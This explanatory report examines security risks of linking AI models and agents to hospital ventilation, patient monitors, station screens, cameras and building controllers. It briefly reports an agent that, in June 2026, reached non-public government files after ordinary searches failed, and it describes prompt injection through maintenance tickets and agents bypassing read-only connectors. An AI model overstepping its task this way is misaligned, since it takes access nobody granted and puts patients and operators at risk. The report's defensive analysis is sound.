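# AI systems connected to hospital monitors, transit displays, cameras and building controls: security risks and safeguards

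## The equipment, the networks and the kinds of AI involved

Operational technology (OT) means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. Examples include building ventilation controllers, badge readers, fire alarms and railway signalling. Early OT ran in isolation on specialised hardware. Owners have since connected much of it to ordinary computer networks, and some now connect artificial intelligence (AI) as well, some of it only to read data and some to change how the equipment runs. An error or intrusion in the AI system can then have physical effects, such as the wrong air pressure in a hospital room or a station platform that fills up because passengers followed directions on a screen.

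In a hypothetical hospital with a few hundred beds, fans and dampers keep the air in isolation rooms at a lower pressure than the corridor so that infectious air does not flow out. A building management system (the computers and controllers that run ventilation, heating, doors and alarms) supervises the fans. Each intensive care bed has a patient monitor that measures vital signs such as heart rate, raises an alarm when one leaves its normal range, and reports to a central station where staff watch many patients at once. The entrances have cameras, and screens in the lobby direct visitors. The facilities department bought some of this equipment and the clinical engineers bought the rest, but parts of every system share the same network switches and cables.

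Hospitals often put medical devices on the same network segments as unrelated equipment. *A Matter of Life and Death* (Dupont, dos Santos and colleagues, 2020) analysed network data from 67 healthcare organisations with 2.3 million devices. In 61 of them, at least one segment mixed medical devices with other operational technology. Some segments held imaging machines alongside cameras or air-conditioning, and others held blood glucose monitors alongside shop tills. The figures are several years old and come only from organisations with a certain kind of monitoring appliance on their networks, so they may not represent hospitals in general.

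It is harder to determine how much OT a hospital has. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) mentions cameras, door controls and air-conditioning, and the security vendor Claroty adds lifts and medicine refrigerators. The trade publication DHInsights repeats an industry estimate of 10 to 15 connected medical devices per bed, or roughly 15,000 in a 1,000-bed hospital. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the count by Dupont and colleagues, whose median organisation had 12,766 devices of all kinds. On average, only 7% of an organisation's devices were OT, which in their count included medical equipment. They could not classify another 9%, which may explain part of the gap.

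### How OT differs from office computing

The isolation room's ventilation works as a loop. A sensor sends a reading to a controller, which compares it with a setpoint (the target value) and, if the two differ, moves a damper or changes a fan's speed until they match. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes much the same loop for temperature and humidity in its September 2023 guide to operational technology (OT) security. Anyone who can change the setpoint can change the air in the room without physical access to the fan.

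Many of the differences NIST lists between OT and office computing follow from this physical effect. Staff can restart an office computer at any time, but restarting a controller often interrupts the process it runs, so operators have to plan the outage days or weeks ahead. A delay that would only annoy an office worker may be unacceptable in a control loop. Office components last three to five years, while OT components last 10 to 15 and some whole OT systems stay in service for more than 20. Patching OT is slow because both the vendor and the operator should test an update before installation, and vendors no longer update some older operating systems. Many old devices also lack features that are standard on office computers, such as encryption or password protection, and may not have the memory to add them.

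Information security programmes typically put confidentiality first, then integrity, then availability. In OT, safety comes before all three, and confidentiality comes last. NIST rules out any security measure that impairs safety.

The long service lives may be the most awkward of these facts for anyone adding AI. A ventilation controller from 2013 can still be in use in 2026, and its designers had no reason to plan for a language model connected to it. NIST has also begun revising its guide, partly to address changes in the threats to OT (*Pre-Draft Call for Comments*, 2026).

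### The Purdue levels

Engineers commonly sort OT with the Purdue model, which gives each device a level from 0 to 5 based on how close it is to the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025, uses the model to map possible roles for AI. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, in collaboration with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the national cyber agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

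The guidance is voluntary. BP, five technology and security companies and some unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations contributed to it, but no hospital or transit operator is named as a contributor. Its examples are mostly industrial, so the hospital and station examples below are illustrations. The last column gives uses that CISA lists.

| Level | What sits there | Hospital or station example | AI uses |
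|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | The isolation room's pressure sensor and damper | A source of data for training models and for spotting unusual readings |
| 1: local controllers | Devices that regulate one process | The ventilation controller for one ward | Small pre-trained models that detect local faults, balance loads or help to hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | Consoles and software that oversee one process | The engineer's console for the hospital's air handling | Models that find early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
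| 3: site-wide supervisory | Systems that oversee the whole site and store its past readings | The building management server, or a rail control centre's record of trains and signals | Forecasts of maintenance needs, and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office systems | Maintenance tickets and staff rotas at Level 4; the hospital group's corporate network at Level 5 | Language models and agents for business processes, and analysis of OT data together with office data |

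Patient monitors and lobby screens fit this scheme only loosely because it was developed around factories. By analogy, a bedside monitor belongs near Level 1 and the central station at Level 2. A lobby screen counts as office equipment on the network, though its text can cause a crowd to move.

According to CISA, predictive models are mostly used at Levels 0 to 3, close to the equipment. Language models are mostly used at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that staff have exported from lower levels. The levels describe the function of systems rather than their wiring. NIST advises firewall rules that let only neighbouring levels communicate. But in the mixed network segments that Dupont and colleagues found, a camera and a scanner may be able to communicate directly, regardless of what the diagram shows.

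### Security and functional safety

The nine agencies define security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and of the systems that hold it. They define functional safety as the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly, a definition that comes from the engineering standard IEC 61508.

Security and functional safety can fail separately or together. A thief who copies footage from the hospital's cameras breaches security without putting any patient in physical danger. If a worn controller lets the isolation room lose its low pressure, functional safety fails without any intruder. An outsider who changes the pressure setpoint causes both kinds of failure. A hospital can therefore protect an AI system perfectly against intruders and still have an unsafe one, because the model's own commands may be wrong.

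The two aims can also conflict. Locking a console after a few idle minutes is good practice in an office, but in a control room it could delay an operator who needs to act within seconds. NIST therefore wants strict control of access to OT that does not hinder the people running it.

Some industries back up their ordinary controls with a separate safety system. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and it brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed threshold. Engineers often keep it independent of the main controller so that a failure there does not disable it, although some newer designs let the two communicate. According to NIST, the best-known version of these systems is typically found in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear facilities, so a hospital's ventilation may not have one.

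### Four kinds of AI

CISA adopts a broad legal definition of AI that covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments to pursue goals set by people. The agencies count some conventional control logic as AI, but they concentrate on newer techniques because these raise harder safety and security questions.

A predictive model learns from past data to estimate something unknown. The agencies describe a fictional case in which a model uses a generator's sensor readings and maintenance records to predict a failure 30 days ahead. If the prediction is wrong, the owner may replace working equipment too early.

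An optimiser searches for the settings that best meet a goal, such as the fan speeds that use the least electricity while keeping an isolation room at the required pressure. CISA treats optimisation as a use of AI rather than a separate type. Separating optimisers is still useful because their output is already a setting, which can be applied to the equipment with little further processing.

Large language models produce text in response to text, and sometimes to images. Their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. A model may also make up a plausible reading or procedure. In guidance that mostly asks owners to consider things, CISA and its partners conclude that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

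An AI agent chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with little or no human direction at each step. Many agents are language models with access to these tools, but an agent can also combine other techniques.

AI agents in hospitals so far seem to work mainly in office systems. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems scale AI agents*, executives describe mostly administrative uses. At Intermountain Health, a group of 33 hospitals, an agent sorted more than 150,000 IT incidents in five months. Mass General Brigham had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. These accounts come from managers and cover only the systems they know of.

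There are probably others. *Bots in charge* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey in which 72% of health industry leaders said that AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal approval from IT. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) gives details that make the number less striking. Imprivata, which sells login and access software, surveyed 250 US health care leaders, and the 72% reported such deployments "at least occasionally", so a single unapproved note-taking program would be enough for a yes. The figure is some evidence that IT departments lack a full list of their AI systems, but it doesn't show how many agents could reach equipment.

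### Reading, advising and write access

How much an AI system can do depends more on its authority than on its type. A simple predictive model that controls a fan can cause more physical harm than a sophisticated language model that only drafts letters. This authority comes in three degrees.

Suppose a model estimates how clogged an isolation room's air filters are. If it only reads pressure data and draws a graph, it cannot move a damper. If it recommends raising the airflow, its role is advisory, and the engineer can refuse. If it raises the airflow setpoint itself, it has write access, which is permission to change a device's settings or output.

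Reading data still carries some risk. CISA points out that pooled operational data can help an intruder plan more precise damage. A connection built for reading may also permit more than its builder intended.

An AI system that only gives advice can have physical effects even without write access to equipment. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, describe a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences, who deals with at least eight kinds of AI in one shift. She corrects AI-written summaries and orders. While she is checking on one patient, a "virtual nurse", whose name and location she never learns, sends her to another who is at risk of falling. The alert changes no device, but it takes her away from the first patient's bedside. A composite cannot show how often this happens, but it does show why a person between the AI and the equipment is not automatically a safeguard,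 since that person may have little time to judge the advice.

An AI system with write access can leave people no time to judge its actions before they take effect. CISA distinguishes "passive" systems, whose recommendations pass through people, from "active" ones, which directly influence control, and warns that problems in an active system can grow before operators notice them. The agencies therefore favour human involvement in critical actions and a way to return to conventional or manual control.

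### Four routes to harm

An AI system can contribute to physical harm by making an error, acting on manipulated input, serving as an attacker's tool, or exceeding its task. These call for different safeguards. For example, a login check may stop an intruder but can't correct an authorised model's bad forecast. An interlock is an independent mechanism that blocks an unsafe action whatever the main controller requests. It can help in all four cases, but only if someone foresaw the unsafe action.

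A model can make errors even when no one attacks it. If it was trained on data from the isolation room before the hospital changed the filters, it may keep predicting as if the old ones were in place and recommend too little airflow. Engineers call this loss of accuracy over time model drift.

An attacker can manipulate a model's input without altering the model itself. For example, an intruder might send a false pressure reading to an optimiser, which then chooses a setting based on that reading rather than the room's actual pressure. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which they follow text or images placed in their input as if these were the user's instructions. A maintenance ticket could carry such text from an office system towards the equipment.

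An attacker can also use AI to find weak devices and break into them, or take over an account through which an AI system already has write access. Even a hospital that has never bought an AI product is exposed to the first kind of attack. CISA expects AI-enabled attacks on OT to increase as more AI systems go into use, but it gives no figures.

An AI agent exceeds its task when it takes unauthorised actions to finish an assigned job. According to ICT&health's *AI-agenten hacken zorgsystemen om gegevens te vinden*, an OpenAI agent did this in June 2026, when it reached non-public files of a Medicare statistics service after ordinary searches for Australian spending on medicines failed. The case involved no physical equipment, and the Australian government said that the service had no connection to Medicare claims, payments or individual patient data.

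## How AI systems are connected to buildings, transit and clinical devices

A language model only produces text, so it can cool a hospital ward only if other programs convert that text into commands that a ventilation controller accepts. *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings* (2025) describes agents that adjust airflow and setpoints in response to a typed complaint about a stuffy room.

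### From a typed complaint to a moved damper

Suppose a nurse types "the ward is too warm" to an AI assistant that her hospital has connected to its building management system. The hospital built the connection with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking language models to outside tools and data. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) describes three parts of an MCP system. The host is the AI application that the nurse uses. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as one for reading the ward's temperature. A client inside the host handles the connection to each server.

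1. The nurse logs in and types her complaint. The hospital's login system checks who she is. Whoever configured the assistant has already decided whether nurses may request changes or only information.

2. The model receives her message with a list of available tools and has to work out which data point belongs to her ward. That can be hard. According to Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, building systems use cryptic point names that differ between manufacturers, and language models match them less accurately when the equipment is complex. Nobody checks the model's choice at this step.

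3. The model reads the temperature through one tool and then proposes a call to another, which would lower the setpoint to 22 °C. In the sequence that *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) sets out, the client routes the call and the host applies its policy before anything runs. The host may run the call, refuse it or show the nurse a confirmation box. She knows whether she wants a cooler ward, but she probably can't tell whether "analog value 12" is her ward's setpoint.

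4. The MCP server receives the call. Here it also acts as the gateway, which translates the call into the building's own protocol. It can check a password or token, and whether its owner has enabled writing. The facilities department or its contractor chooses these settings.

5. The gateway sends the command over BACnet, a common protocol for building equipment. BACnet represents each piece of information as an object with properties. The OPC Foundation's *Introduction to BACnet* lists the present value, the units, alarm limits and command priorities among them. Priorities settle conflicts between commands to the same object, so a smoke-control command can override one for comfort. Many older devices carry out a command without verifying who sent it.

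6. The ward's controller stores the new setpoint and opens a damper to let in more cool air. It may reject a value outside a permitted range, but only if an engineer programmed one.

7. The assistant reads the setpoint back and tells the nurse that it is now 22 °C. This confirms that the write succeeded, but the ward may not have cooled. With a stuck damper, the ward would stay at 26 °C while the record showed the correct setpoint.

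No single person checks every step from the request to the change in airflow. The nurse knows the ward and the facilities engineer knows the equipment, but the engineer may never see the request. Unless someone has planned for it, nobody checks whether sending more air to the ward will disturb the low pressure in the isolation room next door.

Neubauer and colleagues divide the commands that a language model issues by itself into low-stakes ones, such as comfort setpoints, and ones with direct safety implications, such as emergency ventilation. Commands for a hospital ward are harder to classify because the air that keeps patients comfortable also helps maintain the pressure differences between rooms.

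The controller in step 6 runs its fast loop as it did before the hospital installed any AI, and the model changes only the target. One reason is speed. In the review by Neubauer and colleagues, one system for controlling chillers, the machines that cool water for air-conditioning, took about two seconds per decision. That is fast enough for deciding every few minutes which chillers to run, but too slow for control loops that must respond in less than a second.

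### Connectors and write access

The confirmation box in step 3 is optional. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification of 28 July recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but leaves the design of that interaction to each application. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* also notes that the standard specifies no approval mechanism before a tool runs. Two hospitals could therefore install the same connector and get different protection, depending on which assistant they use.

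A server's developer can label each tool, and hosts can use these labels to determine when to ask the user for approval, according to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's blog. A host might run a tool marked read-only without asking, and show a warning before running one marked destructive. Hosts should treat a tool with no labels as able to make destructive changes, though they vary in how strictly they follow this rule.

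The labels are hints and do not restrict what a tool can do. A server's developer can mark a tool read-only even if it changes settings. For firm guarantees, the project recommends network controls or sandboxing, which means running a program in a confined environment.

Developers of open-source connectors for BACnet have handled write access in different ways. *BACnet MCP Server*, whose version 0.4.0 dates from September 2026, has one tool for reading a property and another for writing one. Only the reading tool is labelled read-only, and an assistant that ignored labels would treat the two alike. Authentication is off until the owner turns it on.

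The connector *rusty-bacnet-mcp* (jscott3201, 2026) includes tools for changing points in a building's control system, which return an error until the owner changes a single setting. As of May 2026, the project had planned but not yet built finer controls: trial runs, lists of points that an agent may or may not change, caps on command priority and a permanent log. Until those exist, changing that setting seems to open every writable point at once.

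*brick-bacnet-mcp* has no write tool, so a model cannot change a setpoint through it. Its developer left writing out to limit the compliance burden. The connector also has no authentication and assumes a trusted local network, which is a strong assumption in a hospital where cameras and scanners share network segments. It sorts data points into standard categories by their names. According to its documentation, a match rate of 30–50% is normal on a first run, but the developer would want at least 70% before relying on the result. Someone who asked a model to list every fan in the building could therefore get an incomplete list with no sign that anything was missing.

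All three are developers' tools rather than documented deployments, but they illustrate what changes when a read-only connector gains write access. If the model in step 2 picks the wrong ward through a read-only connector, the nurse gets the wrong ward's temperature and may notice. With write access, the same mistake cools another ward, where the staff didn't request the change and have no reason to suspect the assistant. The controller usually has no record of the nurse, because the command came from the gateway. Unless the host or gateway keeps a log, the facilities department may be unable to find out who requested the change.

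Habchi, who developed *brick-bacnet-mcp*, discussed write access on a forum run by Project Haystack, which maintains a naming scheme for building data. He assumed that before accepting it, integrators (the contractors who join equipment from different manufacturers) would want fixed limits, approval of each change before the system sends it, and an easy way to undo it. Neither he nor the person he was talking to was an integrator, so this is an informed guess, though it overlaps with the controls planned for *rusty-bacnet-mcp*.

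Owners may not choose the read-only option even when they have one. According to the Model Context Protocol post, about 17% of users turn on the read-only mode offered by GitHub, a service for storing and sharing software code. Many of the others presumably need to make changes, and working with software code is only loosely comparable to controlling ventilation.

A read-only connector restricts only what an agent does through that connector. The computer running it still has a network path to the controllers, so an agent that can run code on that computer might send them commands without using the connector. The MCP project similarly says that the risk of any tool depends on what else is available in the same session.

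### Vendor clouds

The AI model often runs in a supplier's data centre, although all the software in the nurse's example could run inside the hospital. Building-control companies are also moving parts of their products into data centres.

Tridium, owned by Honeywell, makes Niagara, a software platform for building controls with more than a million installations worldwide. *Tridium Goes All In on the Cloud* (2026), an enthusiastic trade-press article, describes several new services. One lets a technician connect to a building's Niagara system from any web browser, without extra hardware or a virtual private network (VPN, an encrypted connection into the site's network). Another copies past readings to storage on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where other companies' analytics and machine-learning models can use them. The data passes over a new connection to the outside, although the article's claim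 that avoiding new gateway hardware is a security advantage may be partly true.

The storage service, as the article describes it, sends data out. Remote access also lets people control the building. In slides on using Niagara with AI, Tridium also advertises an interface that lets outside applications read live data and push changes directly to a Niagara system. A language model connected to that interface would have write access even if nobody at the hospital had installed an MCP server.

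Another service, FoxC, was still in beta testing in 2026. In its roadmap slides, Tridium (2026) presents it as a way to connect equipment at many sites to one central supervisor without a VPN, and reserves the right to change the plan. FoxC uses connections that start inside the building, so the owner doesn't have to open the firewall to incoming traffic, which removes one common way in. But once such a connection exists, data can usually travel along it in both directions, so "no inbound firewall openings" doesn't mean that no commands can come in.

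In their December 2025 guidance, the nine agencies prefer pushing data out of operational technology (OT) for AI to use over giving the AI lasting access to the network. CISA notes that some OT devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. A hospital could therefore gain a cloud connection just by replacing a worn-out controller. The agencies advise buyers to ask whether the product can run on site, where the supplier hosts its models, and whether the operator can switch the AI features off.

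### Ventilation and energy control

Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models for heating, ventilation and air-conditioning, published between 2023 and March 2026. None reported sustained use in daily operation. Four reached the pilot stage, and two of those described the same project. Of the 15 studies mainly about control, 12 tested their systems only in simulation. Academic publication trails engineering practice, as the reviewers acknowledge, so companies may be further along than the literature suggests.

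In Office-in-the-Loop, the best-documented trial, Sawada and colleagues gave a language model overhead heat maps of a real office, comments from its workers and sensor readings, and the model issued temperature setpoints. They reported energy savings of 47.9% over two periods totaling about seven and a half weeks when the model worked without additional methods. People stayed involved throughout, and Neubauer and colleagues do not count the trial as autonomous control of a safety-critical system.

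The saving of nearly half comes from one office, and no independent team has repeated the trial. The trial lasted seven and a half weeks, which is too short to cover a full year of weather. A bad setpoint that is tolerable in an office for an afternoon would be unacceptable in an isolation room.

The closest match to a hospital is a study of hospital chillers. It was presented as a field study, but Neubauer and colleagues found from its methods section that the tests took place in a simulation calibrated to the plant, which makes it weaker evidence. What appears to be the same study reported a 1.9% gain over an expert's settings. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the buildings and baselines differ, but 1.9% may be a better guide to the gains still available where skilled engineers already run the plant well.

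Many of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which newer models now far outperform. Most of the research relied on models hosted by commercial suppliers, so the model runs in the supplier's cloud while the controller stays in the building. Better models may well make fewer mistakes with point names than these studies found, but they don't replace the missing field tests. Neubauer and colleagues argue that greater capability alone would not justify giving models autonomous control.

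Other projects provide information about buildings but don't control them. *A Zero-Shot Multi-Agent Framework for Human-Building Interaction via Programmatic Reasoning* (2026) presents a prototype that answers questions about a building from occupants, engineers and managers, and leaves control through the building management system as a next step. Neubauer and colleagues judged only three studies close to practical use. One of these extracts information from building documents, and it improved coverage by about 30% on material from 13 real buildings. Neubauer and colleagues see more promise in this kind of work, such as tidying point names and helping staff find the right manual, than in letting a language model run the plant.

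Older techniques are still more common for control itself. Model predictive control plans settings ahead using a mathematical model of the building, and reinforcement learning finds good settings by trial and error, usually in simulation. Neither is routine in ordinary buildings, although Google has let AI control data-centre cooling directly, within engineered safety limits.

In *Niagara 5, Cloud Evolution, and the Shift Toward Intelligent Buildings* (2026), Tridium's chief product officer, Stephen Holicky, says that MCP will let language models interact with Niagara in a trusted way. The interviewer expects AI to become an "operational participant" inside building systems. Neither names a building where this has happened or gives a measured result. The documentation for *brick-bacnet-mcp* also lists agent platforms from Johnson Controls, Honeywell and Siemens, but the sale of these products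 doesn't show that agents are adjusting the air in hospitals.

### Clinical monitoring and imaging

Clinical AI usually works on copies of a device's data and doesn't change the device's settings. In imaging, a scanner sends its pictures to the hospital's archive, and software analyses them and marks a suspicious area or moves an urgent case up the radiologist's queue. Radiology departments have used such software for years. It is advisory because a radiologist still reads the scan, but moving one patient up the queue makes another wait longer.

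Many hospitals forward alarms from patient monitors to nurses' phones. A filter between the monitor and the phone determines which alarms get through. The filter has no write access to the monitor, but it can still affect patient care, because a nurse in another room may not come if it holds back a real alarm. Any claim of benefit therefore needs to include both how many alarms the filter removed and how many of those were real. A reduction in the total proves little by itself, because a filter that blocked every alarm would show the largest reduction.

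AI software that filters alarms from hospital monitors may run in the monitor, on a hospital server or in a vendor's cloud. If it runs in the cloud, the hospital needs to know what happens to alarms when the connection drops. Forwarding every alarm would be noisy but safer than forwarding none.

The executives who spoke to Becker's Hospital Review gave no sign that hospitals commonly let AI agents change the settings of bedside monitors or other clinical devices.

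### Advertising and passenger information screens

AI agents have done more with advertising screens than with ventilation. According to Digital Signage Today's *Broadsign AI agent executes agentic AI OOH campaign* (2026), an agent from Broadsign, which runs an outdoor advertising platform, worked with an agent from the marketing agency Draft Digital to carry out a campaign for a Dutch charity lottery on screens owned by Global Netherlands. The agents chose the audience and venues, set up the campaign, handled and approved the advertisements, and made the purchase.

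In effect, the agents had write access to public screens, and AI was involved even in the approvals. However, the account comes from a July 2026 press release, and the claim that the campaign was the first of its kind is Broadsign's own. The release includes no measured benefit, such as lower costs or more lottery players. The agents relied on Broadsign's sales software and data systems, so the decisions seem to have been made on suppliers' computers, away from the screens.

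The release describes the sites only as premium outdoor advertising space and doesn't mention stations. If a station shows advertisements and train directions on the same screens through the same content system, an agent with permission to place advertisements may also be able to change the directions, unless the operator gives it a separate account with narrower rights. A change to the directions could be dangerous because a wrong platform number can send a crowd the wrong way, whereas a wrong advertisement is usually just embarrassing.

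### Camera analytics

Camera analytics software turns video into outputs such as a count of people on a platform or an alert that someone has entered a plant room. The analysis can run inside the camera, on a server in the building or in a vendor's cloud. Running it in the camera keeps most of the footage on site, while using a cloud service means sending a steady stream of video or images out of the building.

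By itself, the software only reads and advises, and a guard decides whether to respond. It gains write access to equipment when an operator connects its output to that equipment. For example, one system might unlock a door when it recognises a face, and another might slow the ventilation when it counts no one in a room. Office-in-the-Loop is a mild example of the second kind, since overhead heat maps of the office helped to determine the setpoints.

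Privacy law also affects how AI systems connect to building controls. Neubauer and colleagues point out that European data-protection rules cover presence detection and thermal imaging of occupants, which makes it difficult to send such data to a model in a vendor's cloud. They favor models that run on the premises, but found little testing of these in buildings so far.

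## Weak points in monitors, displays, cameras and building controllers

A ventilation controller that carries out commands from an AI system's gateway will often carry out the same commands from anyone else who can reach it. In October 2026, attackers used this kind of weakness to take over the systems running fridges and freezers in hundreds of French supermarkets and switch them to heating overnight. More attacks followed across Europe in November. According to The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026), experts found no evidence that AI was involved.

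A supermarket freezer is a reasonable stand-in for a hospital's building controls because both have a sensor, a setpoint and a controller that technicians can adjust remotely. Danfoss, which made some of the hacked equipment, is also one of the world's largest makers of ventilation and air-conditioning equipment, according to Food & Drink Business.

### Recurring weaknesses

According to Comparitech's *Critical Infrastructure at Risk*, many building devices trust any sender because engineers designed BACnet and Modbus, another common control protocol, for closed networks. A password on the engineer's console may not help, because an intruder on the network can send commands directly to the controller.

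Even when a device requires a password, its owner may never have changed the factory one. Manufacturers often print these passwords in public manuals, so a single password can open every unit that still uses it. From 20 to 30 October 2026, the security company Lupovis recorded login attempts aimed at Danfoss refrigeration controllers. Most of the attempts used published factory passwords, its chief executive said in Help Net Security's *Cyberattack hits French blood banks* (2026). Vincent Strubel, who heads France's national cybersecurity agency, blamed the October attack on direct exposure to the internet and weak passwords, according to The Korea Times' *Caught cold* (2026).

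Old software is harder to fix than a password. Danfoss said most of the affected systems were older products that no longer received updates. The American manufacturer Copeland identified a flaw in controllers it had discontinued. In ITPro's *A freezer should never accept an instruction to heat to 50°C*, Daniel dos Santos of the security company Forescout describes a gap between the equipment's "useful physical life and its supported digital life".

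Even owners who know about a weakness may not be able to remove it in time. Sabcobel, which operates refrigeration for Delhaize supermarkets in Belgium, started protecting its customers' equipment after the French attack. Its chief executive said the units needed physical modifications. About three weeks later, attackers hit dozens of Delhaize and Carrefour stores in Belgium and Luxembourg.

Suppliers often keep remote access to equipment they install or rent out, so the owner's security depends partly on the supplier's. In TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators*, the Swedish supermarket chain ICA said that all 23 of its affected stores had connected their refrigeration outside the centrally managed network. The attacks did not affect its central IT systems. A security team monitoring only the central network could have seen nothing unusual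 while food was thawing in the stores.

The same problem is now appearing with AI. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 37% of organisations were using or piloting AI for automation, optimisation or process control. Of the AI deployments in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection, and respondents did not know whether another 26% could. The AI platform, the cloud host and the automation vendor each supply part of the system, but SANS found that none of them documents whether the combination can send commands. Respondents chose to take part, so the exact shares matter less than the number who were unsure.

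In a flat network, most devices can contact most others, so an intruder can use one weak device or office computer to reach the rest. According to Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (2026), a report by Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory found that more than 70% of attacks on operational technology began in office IT. In the past incidents covered by the report, the early phase of an intrusion lasted 185 days on average. That would leave time to notice an intruder if someone was watching the connection between the office network and the equipment.

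Disconnecting a network from the internet doesn't close every route into it. In the SANS survey, 24% of respondents named compromised removable media as an entry point, up from 15% a year earlier. These include USB drives and engineers' laptops, which maintenance staff carry into isolated plants to install updates.

### What the exposure counts mean

An exposed device is one that a computer elsewhere on the internet can contact directly. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted an average of about 134,000 hosts (computers or devices at an internet address) running industrial control services in early 2026, up roughly 4% from about 129,000 in 2024 (*State of the Internet 2026 preview*, 2026). These identifications can be uncertain. In August, Censys removed some hosts that it judged unlikely to be real control devices.

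For 2024, Palo Alto Networks and its partners reported 19.6 million distinct OT devices and services at 1.77 million internet addresses. Even the number of addresses, which had grown by 41.6% in a year, was about 13 times what Censys found. The two companies evidently define and identify OT differently, and one device can offer several services. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026), which uses scans by the security company Bitsight, also describes the counts as flat. The slow growth that Censys reports therefore seems more believable than rapid growth, though neither total is a reliable count of dangerous equipment.

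Much of the exposed equipment controls buildings. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Research Report* describes Censys data from 2024 in which more than half of over 40,000 exposed American devices used building-control protocols. Tridium's Niagara topped Palo Alto Networks' table of exposed products, but it is so widely installed that it would probably rank near the top even if its owners were no more careless than others.

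An exposed device can be easier to find than its owner. About 70% of exposed industrial hosts are on consumer and mobile networks, according to Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), often behind a cellular modem at an unstaffed site. In those cases, internet records list the phone company, which has no authority over the equipment. In July 2026, CISA warned that attackers had reached exposed controllers at American water systems, changed the passwords and disconnected the devices. Some communities had to boil their water, and some operators ran their plants by hand for extended periods. CISA noted that a supplier may have installed a modem that isn't in the operator's records.

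An exposed device is not necessarily exploitable. It may have a strong password and current software, or it may let outsiders read a temperature but not change it. A scanner usually identifies only the name and version of a service, and the owner may have blocked the dangerous function without the scan detecting it. Conversely, a device that looks up to date may still have its factory password.

A table of European countries, including Turkey, in Censys' *Inside Russia's Camera-Hacking Espionage Campaign* adds up to about 1.05 million cameras reachable from the internet. Just over 87,000 of them, or one in twelve, were on hosts that appeared to have a flaw attackers had already exploited somewhere. Many of these flaws were in other software on the host. In the Netherlands, Censys found more than 45,000 cameras and almost 2,000 hosts that appeared to have such a flaw, but only 541 services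 with a known exploited flaw in the camera software.

Censys still treats the larger figure as a minimum, because access to one program on a host can often lead to control of the whole host. The count also leaves out weak passwords and unreported flaws. The figure is a minimum only if the version checks are right, and Censys says that the hosts "appear" vulnerable.

Anyone on the internet can watch some cameras without breaking in. Modat (2026), a Dutch internet-scanning company, tested 973,819 exposed video services in March and received a live picture without a password from 8,074, or 0.8%. Bitsight had earlier found more than 40,000 unsecured cameras, some in hospitals and on public transport, according to 404 Media's *40,000 Cameras, From Bird Feeders to Baby Monitors, Exposed to the Internet*. The two companies used different methods, so the lower number doesn't show that owners have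 secured their cameras since.

More than 80% of the industrial hosts in Censys's full report also ran an ordinary IT service, such as a web page or remote login, according to Help Net Security's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026). An intruder may therefore not need to know any building protocols. Obscurity is also becoming a weaker defence, since 39% of respondents in the SANS survey had seen automated scanning and exploitation of exposed OT devices.

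The software that connects AI to other systems is spreading across the internet much faster than the equipment. Censys counted 267,915 addresses running such software in July 2026, up 63% in nine months. The most common was n8n, which can link AI agents to other services and stores the passwords for those services. Of the n8n servers that reported a version, 76.1% ran a version with at least one critical flaw. Sabin (2026) notes in *AI's growing internet footprint* that this does not establish that an attacker could exploit those servers. But if a hospital used such a server to reach its building management system, an intruder who took the stored password could change setpoints without attacking the controllers.

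### Patient monitors

An intruder who controls a patient monitor could make it show false vital signs or stop it from reporting. False abnormal readings could lead to unnecessary treatment, although a nurse who looks at the patient may notice the mismatch. False normal readings may be more dangerous because staff would have no reason to visit the bedside.

The best-documented weaknesses are in the Contec CMS8000, a monitor made in China and used in hospitals, clinics and homes in the United States and the European Union. On 30 January 2025, CISA and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both warned about it. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) describes a hidden function in all three versions of the software the agency tested. The monitor tries to contact a fixed internet address and, if it succeeds, copies files from there over its own software. It doesn't check where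 the files came from or record which ones it has replaced.

Public records linked the address to a university with no apparent connection to the manufacturer. CISA concluded that the function was very unlikely to be an ordinary update system. To test it, CISA built a simulated network, invented a patient and attached a blood pressure cuff, an oxygen sensor and a heart monitor to the CMS8000. As soon as the device started, it sent the patient's details and sensor readings to the simulated address.

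The test showed what the monitor would do, but CISA saw the device only try to contact the real university address, not communicate with it. Researchers at Claroty later disputed the word "backdoor", arguing that the function was more likely the result of insecure design than of malice, partly because Contec's manuals mention the address. The risk to a hospital is similar either way, because whoever answers at that address could replace the monitor's software.

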